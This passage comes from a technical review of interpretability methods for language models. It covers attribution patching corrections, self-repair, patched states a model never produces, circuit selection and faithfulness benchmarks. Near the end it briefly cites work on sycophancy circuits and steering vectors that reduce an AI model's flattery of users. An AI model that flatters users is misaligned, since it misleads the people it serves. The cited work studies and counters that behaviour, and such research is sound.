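| Mary and John, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
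| Comparing years, GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Comparing years, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Comparing years, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Comparing years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Factual recall, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Factual recall, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
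| Factual recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

One step helped everywhere except on the Mary and John task in Pythia-410M, where it overshot, as in the worked example. Using five steps corrected the overshoot.

The factual recall results are harder to explain. Integrated gradients along a single head's path should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, yet errors of 32 to 64 percent remained. Too few steps could be the cause, but going from 10 steps to 35 did not reduce the error on the Mary and John task in Pythia-410M. The exact patches and the estimates may instead have differed in some other way. Until someone finds the reason, these corrections look dependable for the Mary and John task in most models but doubtful for factual recall.

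### Learning the error from a few exact patches

A single Hessian-vector product can cover every head at once, but each head's correction then includes its interactions with all the others. In the earlier AND gate example, the first head's corrected score is 0.5, the same misleading score that blending the inputs gives. Isolating one head requires a separate product for that head, which makes exact patching a serious alternative.

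Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches on factual recall in Qwen3-8B, partly because patches run efficiently in batches. Their method, Guided-AP, uses the compute for exact patches instead and learns from the errors these reveal in the gradient scores.

For a single prompt, it works like this:

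1. Score every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Patch 64 neurons spread evenly across the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest.
3. Take the median difference between the exact effects and the estimates.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest scores, and keep their exact effects.
5. Add the median difference to the score of every neuron not yet patched.

This correction works when most errors on a prompt have the same sign. It uses the median because a few errors are huge. If five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.05 and +0.40, the median is −0.03, but the mean is +0.054 and would shift most scores in the wrong direction. The sample also needs to span the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the top-scoring neurons instead, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

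The next table compares methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. The selective methods corrected or patched 256 neurons, except "patching the top scores", which made as many patches as would fit in Guided-AP's running time.

| Method | Error, Mary and John | Error, factual recall | Error, subject-verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
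|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Patching the top scores | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 1.3–2.6 |
| One-step HVP | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 19 |
| Five-step HVP | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169–170 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53–125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with the five-step method took longer than patching all 14,336. Guided-AP gives the most accuracy for the time spent. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it also reduced the error by 11 to 24 percent compared with spending the same time patching the top-scoring neurons. But plain attribution patching was already within 2 percent on this measure, and both Guided-AP and patching the top-scoring neurons found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a shortlist gains little from the extra accuracy.

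Guided-AP can also estimate each head's typical error from earlier prompts and subtract it from later averages. With 1,600 exact patches over 50 calibration prompts, this cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79 percent in two Qwen models. On the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, it raised the error by 52 percent, perhaps because the calibration had measured only heads with large scores. Where the correction helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the computation used in calibration. For a study of 100 prompts, patching more heads instead was better in every setting.

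### When researchers went back to patching

Gradient approximations can fail outside the standard test tasks. *Failure by Interference* looked for circuits for closing one to four brackets in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. In early trials, edge attribution patching and related approximations found no circuit that reproduced the models' behaviour reasonably well. The study went back to exact patching, and to limit the computation it patched only attention heads and left every MLP in the circuit.

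The paper gives no figures for the failed attempts with gradients, so the cause is uncertain. Its patching metric averaged the relative changes in two probabilities. If the gradient attempts used the same metric, its strong curvature would be a plausible cause.

Exact patching didn't always produce a small circuit either. In CodeLlama-7b, five heads were enough for three brackets, counting each head separately at each token position, but GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 for two. This was probably partly because the models spread the computation widely, which better estimates of individual effects wouldn't fix.

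### When to recompute exactly

For whole attention heads, it is often simplest to patch them all, which makes the corrections in this section unnecessary. At the speed assumed earlier, patching Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads takes about three hours for 100 prompt pairs. Patching every neuron at every position is impractical, because there are too many. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

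When a full sweep is too expensive, researchers should patch these parts exactly:

- every part that a conclusion names, including any part it describes as unimportant or as opposing the behaviour;
- the parts with the largest absolute scores, continuing down the list until the measured effects are too small to change the conclusion;
- parts with a reliability score above about 0.3, if the researcher has computed it, and queries or keys whose patches move a lot of attention;
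- random groups of the parts that remain.

Kramár and colleagues guard against false negatives by patching random subsets of the remaining heads together. If each subset contains half of those heads, the chance that ten subsets all leave out a particular head is about one in a thousand. If a subset has a large effect, the researcher can split it and keep patching. This method can still miss an important head if others in its subsets cancel its effect. Testing heads one at a time is a weak check, because even if 64 randomly chosen heads show no large effect, as many as 4.6 percent of the rest, or 46 in 1,000, could still be important at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

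## When patching itself misleads

Exact patching, which the corrections in the previous section treat as the right answer, measures exactly how the output changes when one activation changes. Researchers usually want to know what a part does in an ordinary run, which can be different. Later layers may compensate for the patch, the patch may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, or a patched direction may affect the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

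### Self-repair

Patching measures a part's total effect, which combines its direct contribution to the answer's logit (its direct effect) with the changes it causes in later parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the answer's logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect, even though losing an input should also have impaired later layers.

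They then recomputed the direct effects of the later layers in the damaged run. When they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally push down the top answer's logit, also pushed less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues had already seen something similar in GPT-2 small. When they disabled one of the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, a backup head copied the name instead. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, caused this, but DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout.

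Compensation can hide important heads. In an invented example, heads A and B each add 2.0 to the logit difference, and a later MLP cancels 90 percent of their combined contribution above 2.0. Corrupting a head reduces its contribution to zero.

| Heads corrupted | From A | From B | From the MLP | Total | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
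| B only | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A researcher who patched one head at a time would probably discard both, although together they produce the entire effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models running on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, and removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

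Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP, only the rescaling of the residual stream before the unembedding. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. With $S$ and $S'$ for the scale before and after removal, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ for the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

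Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the scale shrinks by 2 percent, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. It affects a logit difference less, because the first term then multiplies the difference between two logits, which is usually much smaller than either. With a difference of 3, rescaling restores only 0.06.

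More recent models may compensate even sooner. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output often made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. The removal result may reflect a separate self-repair mechanism, and the experiment measured the direction of layer outputs, not the effect on answers. Still, the pattern was absent from GPT-2, the model behind much of the evidence on patching, so results from GPT-2 may understate how quickly newer models counteract a patch.

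A researcher can look for self-repair by comparing each part's direct effect with its patching effect. A large direct effect and a small patching effect suggest compensation, but they could also mean that a later layer cancels the part's output in every ordinary run, in which case the part doesn't matter. Recomputing the later layers' direct effects after the patch shows which layers responded, and patching the suspected parts together shows whether the model's answer depends on them.

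Heimersheim and Nanda consider the problem manageable because repair is usually incomplete. If later parts restore 70 percent of a large effect, the remaining 30 percent is still easy to see. That is a good reason to use patching to list candidates, but a weaker reason to trust their ranking. For example, a head with a direct effect of 1.0 and 90 percent repair scores 0.1, so it ranks below an unrepaired head with a direct effect of 0.2.

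### States the model never produces

Patching a whole head or layer inserts a vector that the model computed, though on a different prompt from the surrounding activations. Patching only part of a vector can create one that the model never computes. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes, some combination of this kind falls outside the shape. In experiments, they also found that adding the average difference between two classes, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching learned directions all moved activations away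 from their natural distribution.

Patching can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which three units read a four-number activation. The circuit classifies the activation as A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero, and as B otherwise. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a B activation into an A, the experimenter adds the A average minus the B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

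| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes both answers to A, so it looks completely successful. But the first answer changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input.

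Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim. If later layers ignore the unnatural part, it doesn't affect claims about the model's output. If the claim is only that adding a vector makes a model choose later rewards, it doesn't matter how the vector produces that effect, as long as the effect holds in new contexts. But if the vector works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, that undermines the claim that the model normally uses this vector to choose later rewards.

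Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones does not reliably show whether the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing. Their chance of ranking a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one was 0.21 to 0.46, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Patches that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

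Liu and Chen's own test reruns the patched model while holding each MLP neuron in the later layers within the range it shows in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If much of the logit difference disappears, the patch relied on unusual activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves the activations towards natural combinations did better in most cases, but still scored only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

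In unmodified models, out-of-range neurons were decisive in 0.0 percent of successful patches that replaced the whole residual stream at one position, and in at most 0.8 percent of successes for the other standard methods. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious directions. On subject-verb agreement, about 30 percent of its successes depended on out-of-range neurons. However, in the models with planted pathways, the same check detected at most 2.6 percent of the cases in which only the combination was unnatural, so such pathways could be common and go undetected.

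Grant and colleagues are optimistic that large sets of test interventions will be enough for many practical projects, and that better training objectives can keep patched states closer to natural ones. Liu and Chen's results in GPT-2 partly support the second idea. When they penalised unnatural activity in later layers during the search for a direction, the share of successes that ran mainly through a planted pathway fell from nearly all to under 5 percent on the pronoun task. The penalty helped little when the search had no access to the genuine directions, and nearly all of the remaining successes still used the planted pathway.

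### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to find a direction within a layer, since a direction can correspond to a single concept more closely than a whole layer does. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, they change only that component of the activation:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \left(v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a\right) v$$

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can find a direction that the model doesn't use.

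A simple example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

An input of 1 has hidden state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 has hidden state (5, 0, 5). Patching the state for 1 from the state for 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as if the patch had replaced the third number, which it left unchanged. Because the direction combines the first two numbers, the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first number changed the dormant second number from 0 to 2.

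MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP compresses 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations don't affect anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the names in the Mary and John task. They searched the MLP neurons in layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. To test each direction, they removed the part of it that doesn't affect later computation and patched again.

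| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part of it that could not influence the output by itself was removed, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Patching every neuron in the MLP (first row) also moved the logit difference slightly the wrong way, so it would be strange if one direction within that MLP normally carried the information.

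Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that information can be spread across directions that later weights partly ignore, and that finding such a direction reveals something about the network. They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the copying network, they applied it to the third number, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8.

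The vector left after that calculation is shorter than length 1, but the patching formula requires a unit vector. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5 again. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden state. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs.

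The two groups also disagree about how strong the GPT-2 effect was. Wu and colleagues regard the result as a failure to find anything, because only 4.2 percent of answers changed on a task GPT-2 solves more than 90 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts usually share the work, and that three parts that each cut the logit difference by half would reliably change the answer. I think Makelov and colleagues are right that the smaller effect still matters, for the same reasons that logit differences are a better measure than counts of changed answers.

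Wu and colleagues' broader point about distributed information is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that this MLP normally carries name order. The direction may still be useful for controlling the model. A researcher trying to locate a disposition should also show that patching the whole part has an effect, or explain why it doesn't.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen found that when pathways that pushed neurons out of range were planted, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task ran mainly through them. So an optimiser will readily use a shortcut if one exists. But in unmodified Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes from searches that excluded the most obvious directions relied on out-of-range neurons.

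### Checking a patching result

Patching several parts together is the most direct protection against self-repair. Testing every pair of heads in Qwen3-4B would take 662,976 patches per prompt pair, so researchers have to choose which heads to combine. Heads with large direct effects but small patching effects are good candidates. Another option is to patch a whole layer, leaving out one head at a time. Wu and colleagues did this when looking for name order in layer 8 of GPT-2. Patching any single head changed no answers, and patching the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20 percent, but leaving out either of them weakened the whole-layer patch the most. Since they counted only changed answers, the individual heads may still have had effects too small to change an answer.

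Adding up the scores of individual parts can also overstate their combined effect, as in the path patching example. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore uses individual scores only to rank parts, then measures the effect of the selected set directly. It patches activations from fine-tuned versions of Pythia-410M into the original model. On two of three tasks, patching five heads or MLPs recovered more than 90 percent of the improvement in the likelihood of the correct answer.

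Comparing noising with denoising can expose redundancy without a search over pairs. In the example with heads A and B, corrupting one head gives a disruption of only 0.09, but restoring one head in the corrupted run gives a recovery of 0.91. The comparison doesn't expose dormant pathways, because they can respond equally in both directions. In the copying network, patching the misleading direction changes 5 into 1 as easily as 1 into 5.

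Matched counterfactual prompts reduce the disturbance from the patch itself. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The rescaling form of self-repair occurred on all of these tokens when the replacement was zeros, on 98.75 percent when it was an average, and on 90.66 percent when it came from unrelated text. Activations from a prompt that differs only in the delay should usually disturb the model less, because most of the head's output stays the same.

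Finally, researchers should report how far patched activations lie from natural ones, both at the patch and in later layers, using the distance between natural activations as a baseline. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but Liu and Chen's results show that the model may not have used its normal mechanism even when the distance is small.

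## Choosing the subgraph and testing it

Attribution and patching score every node or edge, but a circuit is a subset of these parts. Researchers need a rule for choosing the subset from the scores, and then a test of whether the chosen parts together produce the behaviour.

### From a ranking to a subgraph

The simplest rule keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. Sun, for example, kept the top 200. A threshold instead keeps every edge above a fixed score, so the circuit's size varies from task to task. Neither rule checks that the chosen edges join up. Take an invented model with three heads:

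| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| B → output | 0.9 |
| input → A | 0.8 |
| A → C | 0.7 |
| input → B | 0.5 |
| A → B | 0.3 |
| C → output | 0.1 |

The top three edges contain no complete route from input to output. Researchers usually prune nodes that aren't on such a route, and doing so here would delete the whole subgraph.

Greedy search avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. With a limit of three edges, it adds B → output, then input → B, then A → B. No edge in the circuit leads into A, so pruning removes A → B and leaves a total score of 1.4. The route input → A → B → output scores 2.0, but greedy search adds input → B first and reaches the limit before it can add the strong edge into A. An integer linear program can find the better route because it chooses all the edges together, maximising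 their total score while requiring them to connect.

Other methods score and select edges together. ACDC, which *CircuitKIT* (2026) classifies as a search method, tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place. Mask-based methods give every edge a weight between 0 and 1, then train the weights to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible.

Taking interactions into account can matter a lot for small circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits with the same number of edges on a copying task. In the four larger models they tested, the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79 to 99 percent. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to produce faithful circuits.

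### When the scores have no gap

A cutoff is easy to defend if ten heads score near 1 and the rest near 0, but the scores often decline smoothly, as they do in Qwen3-4B. Suppose 100 heads have scores that fall by 3 percent at each rank. Keeping the top tenth gives 10 heads, keeping every head with at least half the top score gives 23, and keeping enough heads to cover 80 percent of the total score gives 48. All three rules sound reasonable, and the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

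A small measurement error could also change which heads make the cutoff, since the scores of the 10th and 11th differ by only 3 percent. *When Attribution Patching Lies* documents far larger errors in individual scores. Reporting the circuit's performance at many sizes is better than justifying a single cutoff.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting those activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Let $m(C)$ be the metric with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ the full model's value, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with everything ablated. *MIB* defines faithfulness as:

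$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. To test this, the researcher removes a subset $K$ of the circuit from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$. If the circuit is complete, $m(C \setminus K)$ should stay close to $m(M \setminus K)$ for every choice of $K$.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts. For every part $v$, there should be some subset $K$ of the other parts such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a substantial difference.

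Suppose a model has four relevant heads, A, B, C and D. With all four ablated, the logit difference is 0.5. Keeping A, B or both adds 2.0, keeping C adds 1.0, and keeping D subtracts 1.0.

| Heads left intact | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (full model) | 2.5 | 1 |
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, C, D | 2.5 | 1 |
| C, D | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, C, D | 2.5 | 1 |
| A, C | 3.5 | 1.5 |
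| B | 2.5 | 1 |

The circuit of A, C and D is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing A lowers the circuit's faithfulness from 1 to 0, but the full model stays at 1 because B takes over. Adding B makes the circuit complete. B passes the minimality test even though removing it alone changes nothing, because removing it after A lowers faithfulness from 1 to 0.

The circuit of A and C scores 1.5 because it omits the head that opposes the answer. A score above 1 therefore means the circuit differs from the model, even though it favors the answer more strongly.

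Testing completeness on every subset quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. The hand-made circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only a sample. Ablating the whole circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact is a check that takes less computation. In the example, ablating A, C and D leaves B, which still gives a logit difference of 2.5, and this is enough to show that the circuit is missing something.

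### How the ablation changes the score

The 26-head circuit originally recovered 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured it with several plausible variations:

- Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of the nodes, gave much higher scores. With edges specified at particular token positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100 percent.
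- Replacing averages with activations from individual corrupted prompts lowered the score when they ablated nodes.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, also lowered it.
- Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a much higher result than dividing the average logit differences. A few prompts had recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent.

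The seven earlier studies they surveyed had all used different procedures, so their faithfulness scores were not comparable.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit must perform. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. Corrupted prompts have the same positions as clean ones, so swapping in a corrupted activation leaves the output intact and the circuit can omit the edge. Zeroing the edge destroys the position information, so the circuit must include it. Earlier researchers had judged three discovery algorithms against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the algorithms used corrupted activations. All three scored perfectly when judged against the circuit that corrupted activations require.

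For time preference, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the components that read the two options and print a label. With a corrupted prompt that changes only the delay, the circuit can omit those components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reached opposite conclusions about the same neurons when it used zero ablation and when it used resampled activations.

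### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes these choices so that researchers can compare methods. Its circuit track has four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, and the final scores come from a private test set.

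MIB avoids choosing a cutoff by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to the whole model. With $C_k$ for the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, it computes two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that promote the right answer, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the model in either direction, and 0 is best. The two can disagree, as these invented methods show:

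| | $f$ at 0% | $f$ at 20% | $f$ at 50% | $f$ at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.225 | 0.425 |
| Method Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

X scores higher on CPR because it overshoots, but Y reproduces the model much better, so CMD is the better metric for explaining what a model does. Real overshoots can be larger than X's. On the Mary and John task in Gemma-2, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, meaning its circuits recovered on average more than three times the full model's effect.

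The next table gives CMD scores for several methods, including two from a later competition.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | ARC Easy, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
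| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Sign filtering and integer programming | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average score on both measures when the MIB benchmark was released. Exact edge patching did surprisingly badly in Qwen-2.5, possibly because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. It also measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating thousands together. Circuits built from whole nodes scored poorly too, because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges as part of it.

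These numbers depend little on how well small circuits perform, because half of the range being averaged lies between 50 and 100 percent of the edges and only a tenth lies below 10 percent. If every circuit with up to 2 percent of the edges recovered nothing and every circuit with at least 5 percent were perfect, the CMD would be about 0.034, which would look excellent in the table. In GPT-2 small, 2 percent is about 650 edges, many more than researchers usually try to interpret. EAP-IG can therefore do well on MIB and still perform much worse than ACDC at the sizes Bayat Makou and colleagues tested.

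MIB also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, so the edges a method picks can be checked directly against the true ones. The score is the probability of ranking a true edge above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.81 with blended activations and 0.71 with blended inputs. Plain edge attribution patching scored 0.73, and exact edge patching only 0.28. Evidently, the methods that best reproduce a model's behaviour are not necessarily the ones that best recover its known circuit.

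*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition built on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight circuit methods. One team combined the scores of several methods. Its hybrid version, which averaged three kinds of edge attribution with a learned mask, reached a CPR of 2.43 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team changed how edges are selected. It resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive edges, and replaced greedy search with integer programming. This gave some of the best CMD scores, though usually by a margin of only 0.01, and it did much worse than EAP-IG on the colour questions in Llama-3.1. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on the Mary and John task was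 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

Overshoot still complicates the rankings. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method with Matryoshka Attribution (2026) and finds that most of Matryoshka Attribution's CPR lead on MIB comes from faithfulness above 1. Average scores can also hide where a circuit fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) separates the questions a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. For Llama-3.1 on the harder ARC set, the test questions split into 464 answered correctly and 122 answered incorrectly. A study of preferences could similarly separate patient from impatient choices.

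### Whether the same circuit returns

Repeating the search can produce a different circuit, even if the first was faithful on one set of prompts. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If the circuits are the same size, an index of 0.8 means that each contains 89 percent of the other's edges.

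Méloux and colleagues first measured how much exact patching scores vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half the mean, and with edge attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. They then ran EAP-IG on 100 datasets, resampled with replacement from the original prompts, for each of three tasks and three models. The average Jaccard index was 0.561. It was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799).

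Sampling noise could account for much of this. In the earlier list of 100 heads, neighbouring scores differ by 3 percent. If the scores vary independently between prompts, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, separating two neighbours by two standard errors takes about 2,200 prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, it takes about 8,900, and few studies use that many.

Some of the unstable circuits also matched the full model poorly. For the Mary and John task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of inputs. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard index to 0.71, below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest. Their results are a strong reason to report stability, but weaker evidence that faithful circuits of a reasonable size are equally unstable.

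Other results suggest that researchers can reduce this instability. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more consistent as the search used more images. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found that CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG, returned more similar circuits than EAP-IG did, at about the same faithfulness. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that discovered circuits vary less than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 across defensible ways of running the analysis, compared with 0.42 for the random circuits.

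Controlling a disposition may not require identifying the exact edges of its circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looked for sycophancy circuits in Gemma-2 2B using two samples of example prompts. The circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but the steering vectors built from them had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Averaging over many features makes the vector insensitive to which edges enter the circuit. This is reassuring for control but doesn't settle which edges the model uses.

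### Comparing whole rankings

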